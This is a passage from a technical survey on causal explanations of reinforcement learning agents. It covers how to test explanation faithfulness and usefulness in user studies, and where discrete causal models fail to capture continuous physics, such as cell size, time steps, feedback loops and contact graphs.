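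The methods above only partly cover such cases. Nashed and colleagues write that MeanRESP could in theory be applied to POMDPs, but they concentrate on agents that see the full state. CEMA's definitions allow for hidden states, but in its tests the car could see the other vehicles' positions and speeds, and only their goals were hidden.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on the question and then on what data or models are available.

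| Question | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What is this action good for? | Action influence model | An expert's graph, a short list of actions, recorded transitions |
| What in the state led to it, and what will it enable? | Distal explanation | The same, plus enough recorded choices to imitate the policy |
| How does it lead to a reward many steps later? | Yu and colleagues' causal world model | Varied transitions with named variables |
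| Which state variable, reward or probability decided it? | MeanRESP | The agent's own MDP, or just its policy for questions about the state |
| How did other agents affect it? | CEMA | A simulator that includes the agent's policy, and a list of meaningful features |
| Why does this policy succeed or fail overall? | Kekić and colleagues' causal reduction | Permission to disturb the agent's actions over many runs |

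How much an explanation should report depends on its audience. In Nashed and colleagues' example of a self-driving car stuck behind a truck, a passenger needs a different explanation from a driver who may have to take over. One goal and one cause, the form of CEMA's answers, is enough for a passenger. Someone working alongside an agent also needs to know what it will do next, so a distal action is worth including. A developer looking for faults needs the details the other explanations leave out, such as the full decision tree, the reward scores from MeanRESP, or every step of a long chain.

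If the policy is a neural network, a developer may also want to know which concepts it uses internally. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) notes that most causal explanations of agents are at the level of the environment or the policy, and proposes a complementary method that uses labelled concepts to shape how a network's internal concepts affect its output.

When the consequences are serious, it makes sense to ask both what the action was good for and why the agent chose it. If a graph of the environment shows that depots lead to more units, and MeanRESP shows that the agent's choice depended on the number of depots, the two explanations are consistent. If MeanRESP shows that the choice depended only on the game clock, the agent did something useful for a bad reason and may fail when the timing changes.

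Neither kind of explanation covers the result of an action. Nashed and colleagues stress that their framework can't be used to explain why an action with uncertain effects turned out as it did. We can explain why the rover drove onto the sand from its policy, but explaining why it got stuck there requires a structural causal model of the ground and the wheels, with the noise inferred from what happened.

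## Testing whether the explanations are true and useful

Suppose a rover takes a detour, and a program explains that the ground ahead is icy and the rover gets stuck on ice. This explanation could fail in three ways, each of which needs its own test. The rover may drive well on ice, in which case the model of the environment is wrong. Ice may indeed stop the rover, but it may take the detour every afternoon whatever the ground is like, in which case the explanation is wrong about the policy. Or both parts may be correct, but the person who hears them still can't predict what the rover will do tomorrow.

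### Does the model predict the environment?

1. Hold back some transitions from training. Include some in which an experimenter chose the action or set a variable, because a model can predict a log well and still be wrong about effects.
2. Score each variable separately and compare the result with the guess that nothing changes. If the number of supply depots changes on one step in fifty, an equation that never predicts a new depot is right 98% of the time.
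3. Test the arrows that the explanation uses. For depots → units, add depots in the simulator and check whether the agent can now train more units than in an identical run without them.
4. If the explanation covers several steps, compare whole rollouts with real runs, since small errors add up.

### Does the explanation match what drives the policy?

An easy first check is to predict the agent's next action from the model behind the explanation. Madumal and colleagues did this with their action influence model. Their program predicts the next value of each variable, finds the variable that would change most, and predicts that the agent will take the action attached to that variable's equation. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the same group predicts the action from a small decision tree instead. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions,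 using the best of three kinds of regression for the action influence model.

| Task | Action influence model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, reduced to four actions | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Cartpole | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| Lunar lander | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Mountain car | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 68.0 |

BipedalWalker is a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, which the action influence model can't handle accurately. The other low scores are harder to interpret because the program's predictions rely on the agent always taking the action with the largest effect, so they can be wrong even if its equations are right. The high scores lack a baseline. If an agent attacks on 90% of steps, always predicting an attack would be right 90% of the time.

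Zhang and colleagues compared their causal graphs with a decision tree and a linear model. In a simplified strategy game, the graphs predicted 86.0% of actions, the tree 80.3% and the linear model 75.3%. In Cartpole, the tree did better, with 94.1% against 91.4% for the graphs. The test used only moments for which the graph contained a cause of the action, so it doesn't measure how often the method finds no cause. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour and don't claim to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

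Even a perfect score can't separate a cause from something that moves with it. In Pong, for example, we could predict an agent's moves about equally well from the ball or from the opponent's paddle, which follows it. To find out which of them the agent uses, we have to move one and keep the other still. The general procedure is:

1. Take a recorded state and note which variable the explanation cites.
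2. Change only that variable, give the altered state to the policy, and see whether the action changes. If the policy is random, compare the probabilities of its actions.
3. Change variables that the explanation leaves out. If the action changes just as easily, the explanation is incomplete.
4. If step 2 had no effect, change variables in pairs. A rover with two ice sensors may not react to a change in only one of them.
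5. Repeat this in many states, including rare ones.

If the agent acts on a belief, we change the observation that led to the belief and let the agent update it.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) automates the search. It starts from one state, changes one variable at a time by the smallest possible amount, and checks the policy's action after each change. It continues outwards from every state where the action stays the same. It returns a connected region of states with the same action, plus the smallest changes that lead to a different action.

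In one example, a taxi is on the same square as its passenger, and the trained agent picks the passenger up. The region contains three states, which differ only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi by one square or the passenger to another stop makes the agent drive instead. The explanation "It picked him up because he was there" therefore passes the test, while one that cited the destination would fail for the other two states in the region. The region around another state, where the trained agent drives south, has 125 states. A half-trained agent drove north there, away from the passenger, and any single change to the state altered its action.

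The search requires a deterministic policy and discrete state variables, and its answer depends on how the user divides the state into variables. It also visits states that could never occur. More generally, changing one input can make it contradict another. If we set the ground to "firm" but leave ice in the camera image, the policy receives an input unlike anything in its training, and its response may tell us little about normal driving. We can avoid this by changing the ground in a simulator, which also updates the image, but then we no longer know which of the two inputs the policy used.

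Kekić and colleagues' method includes this kind of check because it fits a causal model to the effects of random disturbances to the agent's actions. They prove that, for a certain class of nonlinear models, exactly one solution reproduces those effects perfectly.

Some newer agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can be tested in the same way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which we can judge from recorded reasoning and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the reasoning actually helps to produce the action. Only experiments that alter the reasoning can establish mechanistic faithfulness. *Why2Speak* (2026) runs such experiments on a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation, comparing its decisions after complete reasoning, truncated reasoning, and neutral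 filler text. If filler leads to the same decisions as the full reasoning, the content of the reasoning doesn't matter. If the decisions differ, the reasoning has an effect but may still misstate the reasons, so the paper also compares the type of intervention the model states with the type read from its internal activations.

### Does the explanation help a person?

To test the explanations, we randomly assign people to groups that watch the same behaviour with different explanations, or with none. We then show everyone new situations and ask questions that have a correct answer. We should also record people's confidence and opinions, but score them separately.

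*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several questions that a study can ask participants to test an explanation. Asking for the agent's next action is easy to score, but people may guess it, and a single action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds of actions. Asking for the agent's goal covers the whole task, but requires several agents trained on different rewards. Asking which change in the situation would alter the action is close to the policy test above, though a counterfactual explanation often contains the answer.

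Researchers have tested several of the methods from the previous section on people, and three other studies are useful for comparison. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) train a world model to run backwards so that it can generate an image of the situation in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà have a robot in the entrance hall of a university building explain to passers-by which people it had tried to talk to. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that don't use a causal graph.

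| Study | People | Question | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | What will the StarCraft agent do next? | No explanation, or a list of relevant variables |
| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 90 | What will the agent do next, or what should you do to help it? | No explanation, or a causal one |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | 200 | How good is this explanation of a self-driving car? | Explanations written by people |
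| Singh and colleagues | 70 | What made the agent fail? | The same video and snapshots without generated images |
| Love and colleagues | 92 | What would the robot do if somebody else were there? | A description of its decision |
| Towers and colleagues | 100 | Which goal is the agent pursuing? | Guessing |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | What will happen in the next few steps? | Scores for each variable's importance, and earlier states |

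### Prediction with and without causal explanations

Madumal and colleagues divided their participants into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0. Answering "I don't know" every time would therefore score 8 out of 16.

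| Explanation | Mean score | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The percentages come from a second analysis that gave no points for "I don't know". This scoring hardly changed the means, so people seldom chose that answer. Participants given causal explanations predicted more accurately than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or relevant variables (p = 0.034). They made about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight than the group with no explanation. The group given the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group.

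In the distal study, each of the 90 participants took part in three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation, and made four predictions per scenario. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Build something together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

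Distal explanations, which add what the agent will be able to do next, did better than no explanation in all three scenarios. They did significantly better than causal explanations only in the building scenario. The paper doesn't explain why, but people in that scenario had to choose an action that would help the agent, and knowing its next step is useful for that. The causal explanations, which came from action influence models, did significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, so the evidence for them is weaker than it seemed after the first study.

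Adding information to an explanation does not always help. Love and colleagues told one group only what the robot had decided ("I tried to get Person A to talk to me"). A second group also heard the reason, for example that Person A was looking at the robot. A third heard the reason and a counterfactual statement about what the robot would have done otherwise. Each person then answered one question, scored 1 if correct, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 if wrong. The mean scores were 0.06, 0.23 and 0.03, so hearing the reason seemed to help, but adding the counterfactual seemed to cancel the benefit.

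Love and colleagues suggest that the longer explanation may have been too much to take in, or may have made people wrongly think the robot would have preferred to talk to someone else. But the effect is uncertain. Both differences are significant at the 5% level in their regressions, but the means differ by only 0.17 and 0.20, which is less than the standard errors of about 0.23 implied by the reported standard deviations. With one question per person, a repeat of the study could easily give a different result.

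### Explanations that contain the answer

Singh and colleagues found that the generated images greatly improved people's ability to identify what had changed in an agent's environment. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world because the experimenters had removed, moved or blocked an object. They had to pick both the object and the description of what had happened to it, with a one-in-sixteen chance of guessing correctly. People who saw the images were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for people who didn't. The gap was large in all four scenes, although only 27% of the people who saw the images noticed the removal of an object the agent didn't need.

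The experimenters had deliberately trained each agent on one fixed layout, so the generated images resembled that layout. A participant could compare the two pictures and spot the missing object without learning anything about the agent's policy. A control group that saw an ordinary picture of the original layout would show how much the generated images add. This may not matter to a user who only wants to know what to put back.

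The most recent study has a similar weakness. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported an exploratory result in which experienced players of strategy games answered 8 out of 8 questions correctly with causal graphs and 4 out of 8 without. One question asked which type of unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graph has arrows leading from enemy heavy units to the units they affect. The study also collected only sixteen answers. If these were independent, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. One of their experts also read a pair of negative arrows between two types of unit as a contradiction, until the experimenter explained that it meant a trade-off in production.

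### Ratings and trust

Gyevnar and colleagues tested whether people like the explanations produced by CEMA, their method for explaining what a self-driving car does in traffic. They had 54 people write explanations of the car's actions in four scenes, then had 200 others rate a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. People rated the human explanations 0.22 points lower than CEMA's when CEMA's weren't labelled, but there was no reliable difference when they were. The study had no prediction task, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone understand the car better.

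Good ratings can't replace a test of understanding. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgement can favour persuasive explanations. Towers and colleagues showed how far people's opinions of explanations can diverge from their accuracy. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible, and asked people to identify the goal from an explanation, which they would get right 25% of the time by guessing.

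| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The reward forecast helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, the only goal with negative rewards. People were often far too confident, and when they were shown the sentence about the next action, their more confident answers were less accurate. How well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how well they did. Similarly, in the StarCraft study, causal explanations improved people's predictions but did not significantly improve their ratings of how well they understood the agent.

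The results on trust are mixed. Madumal and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between their groups. Gyevnar and colleagues found that people who had already read the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more (by 0.11 points), but those people had read human explanations as well as CEMA's. In Singh and colleagues' study, people who saw the generated images trusted the agent more, although it had failed in every scene they watched. More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. A better experiment would test whether explanations raise trust in a good agent and lower it in a bad one.

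### Does better prediction show understanding?

In four of the eight StarCraft clips, the agent's behaviour was new, and people had to combine causal chains from different examples to predict it. They did only slightly worse on these clips than on the other four, which is some evidence that they weren't just remembering what they had seen.

But people can predict an agent well from a false explanation. Suppose an agent builds depots at fixed times, and its supplies usually run low just as each depot is due. Someone who believes it builds depots because supplies are low will predict most of its actions correctly, and will be wrong only when supplies run low early. A study could combine the policy test with the human test by creating such cases, in which the variable cited in the explanation changes without the variables that usually change with it, and asking people what the agent will do.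 Correct answers would be evidence that the explanation is true and that people have understood it.

A true explanation can also be of little use. Love and colleagues' program generates explanations by changing variables in a causal model of the robot's decision rules. The explanations therefore match the policy by design, but they improved people's answers only a little, if at all.

The studies also cover a narrow range of people and tasks. Most participants were paid online workers watching games, and none were engineers looking for faults in a system they had built. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied them to reinforcement learning only in simple environments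 such as grid worlds and Atari games. Love and colleagues' robot worked among real people, but it followed hand-written rules instead of a learned policy.

### A checklist for judging an explanation

1. *What does it claim?* "This action was useful", "this variable decided the choice" and "the alternative would have been worse" require different evidence.
2. *Does the model get the effects right?* Look for tests on held-out data and on actions or variables that an experimenter set, with "nothing changes" as a baseline.
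3. *Does the action change when the cited variable changes?* Check that changing the other variables has less effect, and that the altered states make sense.
4. *Which policy does it explain?* If a decision tree or another imitation stands in for the agent, find out whether the two agree in the case at hand.
5. *What does the prediction accuracy mean?* Compare it with always guessing the most common action, and ask which cases the test left out.
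6. *Did people answer questions with correct answers?* Ratings of clarity, satisfaction or trust are no substitute.
7. *Could they have read the answer off the explanation?* The test cases should be new, and some should separate the cited cause from things that usually accompany it.
8. *What did the comparison group see?* Beating no explanation is easier than beating a video or a picture with the same information.
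9. *How large is the gain?* Convert it into extra correct answers per person, and check the number of people and questions behind it.
10. *Does it help people notice a bad agent?* An explanation that raises trust in every agent is dangerous.
11. *Are the people and the task like yours?* Results from online workers watching StarCraft may not carry over to an engineer responsible for a robot.

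## Where discrete states and time steps lose the physics

The rover moves one square at a time over ground that is either firm or sandy. Such a model is *discrete*, meaning it has finitely many states and changes only at fixed time steps. Most of the planning and counterfactual methods so far rely on discrete models. Real objects slide, swing and collide continuously, and methods made for short lists of states and actions work poorly on them. The action influence model, for example, predicted only 57% of a simulated walking robot's actions. Dividing space and time causes a few characteristic errors, most of them easy to test for.

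### Cells that are too large

A robot pushes a block and releases it at v = 1 m/s. Friction stops the block after a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². This is 0.17 m if μ is 0.3 and 0.26 m if μ is 0.2. In a model with half-metre cells, a block released near the start of a cell stops in the same cell either way, so its final state is the same for both friction coefficients.

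Pushing the block many times from different points recovers some of the difference between the floors. If the starting points are spread evenly over the cell, the block leaves the cell 34% of the time on the first floor and 51% on the second. But the result is random in the model, when it depends entirely on where in the cell the block started. That position carries over from one step to the next, so the model's noise is no longer independent across steps.

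The error grows over a rollout. Suppose an object moves at a steady 0.2 m/s and the time step is one second. It always leaves a half-metre cell within three steps. A transition table fitted to this motion assigns a probability of 0.4 to leaving at each step, which implies a 22% chance (0.6³) that the object is still in the cell after three steps.

Leaving out velocity causes a bigger problem. A block at rest and a block crossing the same cell at 1 m/s are then in the same state, although they have different futures, so the Markov property fails. When this happens, earlier states improve the model's predictions, which is also how we detected a missing variable in a learned graph. Adding velocity to the state fixes this. Kori and Russo include it among the variables for their tabletop robot, along with whether each object is in contact with another. The cells should also be smaller than any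 difference that matters for the task, such as the distance of about 8 cm between the two stopping points here.

### Cells that are too small

Describing the position and velocity of one object in three dimensions takes six numbers. With 20 bins for each, there are 20⁶ = 64 million states, and a flat transition table needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries per action. The bins are still coarse, since each position bin covers 10 cm of a two-metre table. Halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of states by 64.

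Splitting the table by variable, as we did for the rover, helps only when each variable has few parents. If two objects can collide, the next velocity of each depends on the positions and velocities of both. Its table then needs a row for every combination of these twelve quantities, again about 4 × 10¹⁵ rows. A mostly empty table is a sign that the cells are too small. A million recorded transitions can visit at most one in 64 of a single object's states.

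The usual fix is to replace the table with a function of continuous quantities. *WorldContact* (2026), a learned model of how objects respond to a robot's touch, represents each object as a set of points and stores the position and velocity of every point. A thousand points take 6,000 numbers, however precisely we measure them. A neural network uses these numbers and the robot's motion to predict how much each position and velocity will change over the next time step, and the model adds those changes to the current values.

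This repair loses some guarantees, because neither α-vectors nor Lally and colleagues' bounds on counterfactuals apply directly to a continuous model. A planner can still compare actions by sampling rollouts.

### Time steps that are too long

An object moving at 2 m/s covers 0.2 m in a time step of 0.1 seconds. If the model checks for collisions only at the end of each step, the object can pass through a thin wall. For a small object and a wall 5 cm thick, this happens in 75% of approaches. The check is certain to catch the collision only if the steps are 0.025 seconds or shorter. We can test a model for this problem by halving the step and seeing whether the rollouts change.

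A model fitted to recordings may avoid that mistake, because the recorded objects did bounce off the wall. But long time steps also hide the order of events, so the graph Wang and colleagues learned for the chain of coloured objects had no arrows along the chain.

Shorter steps make rollouts slower and give errors more chances to build up, since ten seconds of motion take 100 steps of 0.1 seconds but 1,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. Parts of the same robot may also need steps of different lengths. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem requires more than two measurements per cycle of the fastest motion. An arm that sways once a second needs only a few measurements per second, while a gripper that vibrates 50 times a second needs more than 100.

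*Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) addresses this by training one model on many step lengths, with the length as an input. The paper argues that each part of the system is easiest to learn at its own rate, and reports that the method needs no additional data. *RAR* (2026) lets a video model change the step length during a rollout. It labels frames by physical time instead of counting them, so two frames 0.4 seconds apart have the same relation whether or not the model generated frames between them. A planner could use long steps while a ball is in the air and short ones around the bounce, but it would need a rule for when to switch.

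We can also remove time steps from the definition of the causal model. In *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2024), a variable is a whole path, such as the block's position at every moment of an interval. The equation for a path may determine its value at each moment using only what has happened up to then. An intervention replaces the path, for instance by holding a gripper still for two seconds. This makes do(·) precise in continuous time, although a computer will usually still have to calculate the paths in small steps.

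### Forces that act on each other

Two blocks lie between walls 3 m apart. Three identical springs, each 1 m long when relaxed, join the left wall to the left block, the left block to the right block, and the right block to the right wall. The blocks come to rest 1 m and 2 m from the left wall. If we hold the right block at 2.6 m, the left one settles at 1.3 m. If we hold the left block at 1.4 m, the right one settles at 2.2 m.

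Each resting position therefore affects the other, which requires a loop in the graph. The causal POMDPs we defined earlier don't allow loops within a time step. If we keep only the arrow from the left block to the right one, the model predicts that moving the right block to 2.6 m leaves the left block at 1 m, which is wrong by 0.3 m.

If we measure often enough, we can avoid the loop, because each block's current position affects the other's velocity a moment later. Luczkow (2020), in *Structural Causal Models for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a graph with no loops can't represent coupled oscillators like these without such a time series. According to *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025), a model with loops is appropriate when we care only about where the system settles, or when we measure it more slowly than its fastest feedback.

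Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, show how to derive such a model from differential equations, which give the rate at which each variable changes. The derivation has three steps:

1. *Write one differential equation per variable.* The rate of change of Xᵢ is a function fᵢ of its direct causes, which may include Xᵢ itself.
2. *Set every rate to zero.* The resulting equations describe the system at rest. Label each one with the variable whose rate it came from.
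3. *Solve each equation for its own variable.* This gives the structural equations.

For a row of blocks, let Qᵢ be the resting position of block i, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the stiffness and relaxed length of the spring to its right. The structural equation is

Qᵢ = [kᵢ(Qᵢ₊₁ − lᵢ) + kᵢ₋₁(Qᵢ₋₁ + lᵢ₋₁)] / (kᵢ + kᵢ₋₁).

With identical springs, each block rests halfway between its neighbours. An intervention holds a block in one place indefinitely and replaces that block's equation.

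We use the labels from the second step to identify which equation to replace. In the two-block example, the equations at rest are 2Q₁ − Q₂ = 0 for the left block and 2Q₂ − Q₁ = 3 for the right one. To hold the right block at 2.6 m, we replace the second equation and get Q₁ = 1.3. If we replaced the first by mistake, we would get Q₁ = 2.2.

Mooij and colleagues prove that we get the same model whether we intervene on the differential equations and then derive the structural equations, or derive the structural equations first and then intervene on them. The proof assumes the system is stable, meaning it settles into the same resting state from every starting point. Each variable must also settle to a single value when we hold its direct causes fixed, which friction ensures for the blocks.

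### Systems that don't settle in one place

Some systems never settle into a steady state. In a standard model of rabbits and wolves, the wolves multiply when rabbits are plentiful and starve when they are scarce, so both populations rise and fall forever. But the structural equations still have a solution in which both populations are constant. A long recording would immediately show that the populations vary, but a single average of each might not.

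The equilibrium equations also omit how long the blocks take to settle. Friction doesn't appear in them, so the model is the same whether the blocks move through air or honey. A robot that has to wait for the blocks to stop moving needs the original differential equations.

A third problem arises when a system's resting state depends on where it started. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) gives the example of an enzyme that binds to a substrate to form a complex, which then turns into a product and releases the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out. The enzyme is never used up, so the amount of free enzyme plus complex always equals the starting total. With the reaction rates from the paper's simulations, the substrate settles at 0.80 if that total is 1 and at 0.31 if it is 2. Both values solve the structural equations, so the equations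 alone don't determine which one will occur.

Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model of these four substances can represent how the resting state depends on the starting amounts. Each substance's structural equation gives the level at which it settles when the other three are held constant. None of the four equations contains the starting total, so together they can't determine the resting state when nobody intervenes.

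Their alternative is a *causal constraints model*, a set of equations, each with a list of the interventions under which it holds. "Free enzyme plus complex equals the starting total" holds unless somebody sets the amount of either. In a market, supply equals demand unless somebody fixes the price. The ideal gas law, which links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, holds under every intervention. If we try to set a pressure and a temperature that are incompatible at the given volume, the model has no solution, whereas a structural causal model would accept both values. For the rabbits and wolves, the constraints have no solution unless the populations start exactly in balance, which is correct because otherwise the populations never settle.

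Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model can represent the resting states of any system of differential equations that has a unique solution under every intervention. To write a compact one, we need to know the equations and any conserved quantities, such as the total amount of enzyme. The models also lacked an intuitive graph when the paper appeared. An ordinary structural causal model may be enough if we restrict the interventions. In the enzyme example, such a model exists for the three substances other than the complex, provided that nobody intervenes on the complex.

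*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) reviews later work by Mooij's group, including models that allow random disturbances and time-varying interventions. A robot that acts while objects are still moving needs a model of their motion as well as their resting state.

### Influences that exist only during contact

A causal graph of ten billiard balls has 90 possible arrows from one ball to another. When two balls collide, only the two arrows between them are active. A fixed graph must include all 90, because any ball can hit any other, so it doesn't help a planner predict what the next shot will affect. A graph that leaves out the arrows for rare collisions predicts that those balls will pass through each other. Luczkow made the same point about learned graphs, which can end up fully connected even though few variables interact at any one time step.

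The fix is a local causal graph, which contains only the arrows active in the current state. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) learns such graphs with a transformer, a neural network that predicts each object's next state from a weighted combination of information about all the objects. Pitis and colleagues had treated large weights as arrows. But a transformer can give an irrelevant object a large weight and still predict well, as long as it gives the relevant objects some weight.

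SPARTAN instead turns each connection fully on or off:

1. For each pair of objects, the network computes a probability from their current states and draws a 1 or a 0. A 0 blocks all direct information from one object to the other in that layer of the network.
2. The program counts the routes through all the layers. If ball 1 feeds into ball 2 in the first layer, and ball 2 feeds into ball 3 in the second, then ball 1 counts as a cause of ball 3.
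3. Training removes as many routes as possible while keeping the prediction error no higher than that of a fully connected network.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on Pong with altered rules, on real traffic recordings, and on CREATE, a simulation in which balls interact with ladders, walls and cannons. The table gives the average number of arrows that differed from a reference graph, then the prediction error, which is in different units for traffic than for the other two tasks.

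| Model | Pong: arrows, error | CREATE: arrows, error | Traffic: arrows, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51, 8.60 | 1.17, 246.6 | 6.84, 0.52 |
| Ordinary transformer | 6.37, 8.83 | 6.29, 265.5 | 10.6, 0.51 |
| One fixed graph | 5.42, 11.36 | 8.77, 277.4 | not applicable |

In the two simulations, SPARTAN's graphs had less than a quarter as many wrong arrows as the transformer's, and its predictions were slightly better. The experimenters had given the transformer an advantage by choosing its threshold for arrows by comparing its graphs with the true ones, which nobody could do in a new environment. The traffic result is weaker evidence because the reference graphs record people's opinions about which vehicles mattered. The fixed graph couldn't be used for traffic because the number of vehicles changes from scene to scene.

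Distance alone would predict these arrows poorly, because a vehicle far ahead in the same lane can matter more than a nearby one in the opposite lane.

The graphs also helped the model adapt. The experimenters changed the dynamics, for example by altering gravity, and gave each model five recorded trajectories from the new environment. SPARTAN had the lowest errors, both on changes seen in training and on new ones. It adapts by adjusting a short list of numbers that represents the change, so it may fail if an object starts doing something entirely new, such as teleporting.

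In the two simulations, Lei and colleagues specified which pixels belonged to which object, so the results don't show that the program can find the objects itself. They also haven't proved that the method recovers the right local graph when the objects vary from scene to scene. SPARTAN predicts the next state from the current one, with no separate input for an agent's action, but planning requires predicting which contacts each possible action would create.

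### A separate graph for each action

*WhatIf* makes the graph depend on the action as well as the state. In its example, a gripper pushes a red block, which hits a blue one. The graph has an arrow from the gripper to the red block and another from the red block to the blue block. If the robot grasped the red block instead, contacts with the gripper's fingers would replace the push, and the arrow to the blue block might disappear.

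To predict what the grasp would have done, the model goes through four steps:

1. It infers the physical situation from the recorded push, including hidden properties such as mass and friction.
2. It rules out pairs of objects that can't interact because of what they are or where they are.
3. A network decides which of the remaining pairs would interact under the grasp and how strongly. In a longer rollout, it does this again at every step, so contacts can begin and end.
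4. The model predicts the results of both the push and the grasp, and adds the difference to what was actually recorded.

If neither action would affect a green block at the other end of the table, the predicted difference for that block is exactly zero and it keeps its recorded position. Any error the model makes about the green block therefore doesn't affect the comparison. But if the model fails to predict that the grasping arm would have knocked the green block over, the difference is also zero, and the model wrongly predicts that nothing would have happened to the block.

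*WhatIf* proposes to test this by copying a simulator's state, running each action with the same random numbers, and comparing the generated graphs with the simulator's record of contacts. It reports no results, so we don't know how often the model would miss a contact.

### A physics engine inside the causal model

Instead of learning the physics, a causal model can use a program that already contains it. Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *COBRA-PPM*, do this for a robot that stacks cubes 7.5 cm wide. The robot sees the blocks' positions with some error and also places blocks inaccurately. To estimate whether a tower will stand if the next block goes at a particular point, the program proceeds as follows:

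1. It draws a possible true tower by adding random errors to the observed positions. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.47 cm in each direction.
2. It sets the target point as an intervention and adds a random placement error, with a standard deviation of 1.57 cm.
3. PyBullet, a physics engine, computes what happens to this tower. Once the errors are fixed, the result involves no chance.
4. The program repeats this 50 times and estimates the probability that the tower stands.

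The robot tries 25 points on top of the tower and discards those with a probability below 0.8. It then places the block at the average of the remaining points whose probabilities are within 0.2 of the best.

Here the physics engine is f in the equation next state = f(state, action, noise). Positions stay continuous, and the engine can take many short time steps between decisions. It computes contacts from the shapes of the blocks, so the causal graph needs no arrows between individual blocks. Without those arrows, the graph can trace a collapse to the placement but can't show which contact gave way.

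Cannizzaro and colleagues first tested the program by having it predict whether 1,000 random three-block towers would stand in a different simulator, Gazebo. It was right 88.6% of the time. Always answering "stable" would have been right about 66% of the time, judging by the paper's other figures.

The simulated robot then added a third block to each of 50 random two-block towers. The comparison method always aimed for the centre of the top block.

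| Condition | COBRA-PPM | Always the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic placement errors, 10 attempts per tower | 471 of 500 (94.2%) | 372 of 500 (74.4%) |
| No placement errors, one attempt per tower | 50 of 50 (100%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

The experiment shows that simulating the physics with realistic errors works better than a simple rule, but not how much the simulation and the errors each contribute. A planner that used the same engine without the errors would have been a useful comparison. The result also does not show a benefit from causal reasoning in particular, because the robot chose its own actions and no confounder affected them. An ordinary simulation with the same errors would therefore have given the same probabilities.

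On a real household robot, the program built a stable tower in 4 out of 5 trials without retuning. In each trial, it started with one block and added two more. The result is encouraging, but with so few trials it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

The error model was also simpler than the errors Cannizzaro and colleagues measured. Placement errors had a standard deviation of 2.77 cm in one horizontal direction and 0.15 cm vertically, but the program used the average of 1.57 cm for all three directions. The program also ignored the average offset in the camera's depth readings. The paper reports that these simplifications did little harm in this task. They could matter more with narrower blocks.

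The robot also chooses each placement without considering the next one. A single decision takes 25 × 50 = 1,250 simulations, and exploring every combination for two blocks would take 1,250², or about 1.6 million. Cannizzaro and colleagues suggest adding a planner such as CAR-DESPOT, which needed 150 seconds per step for a problem with only 12 states. They also warn that the engine would run more slowly with many objects, soft materials or liquids. The engine also needs the size and mass of every block before it can simulate anything.

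## When the environment contains things the model has no variable for

The rover's model has four variables and can only treat anything else that affects the rover, such as a headwind, as noise that is independent at each step. Models like this are *closed*, meaning that the designer lists their variables, objects and outside influences in advance, and the lists don't change however long the agent runs. An agent that allows for distribution shifts still has a closed model if it considers only shifts listed in advance.

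### A wet floor

A delivery robot turns the same corner of a hospital corridor many times a day. The cleaners leave the floor wet on one day in ten. The robot never slips on a dry floor, but it slips on half of its fast turns when the floor is wet. Slow turns are always safe. A delivery is worth 1 with a fast turn, 0.8 with a slow turn, and 0 if the robot slips.

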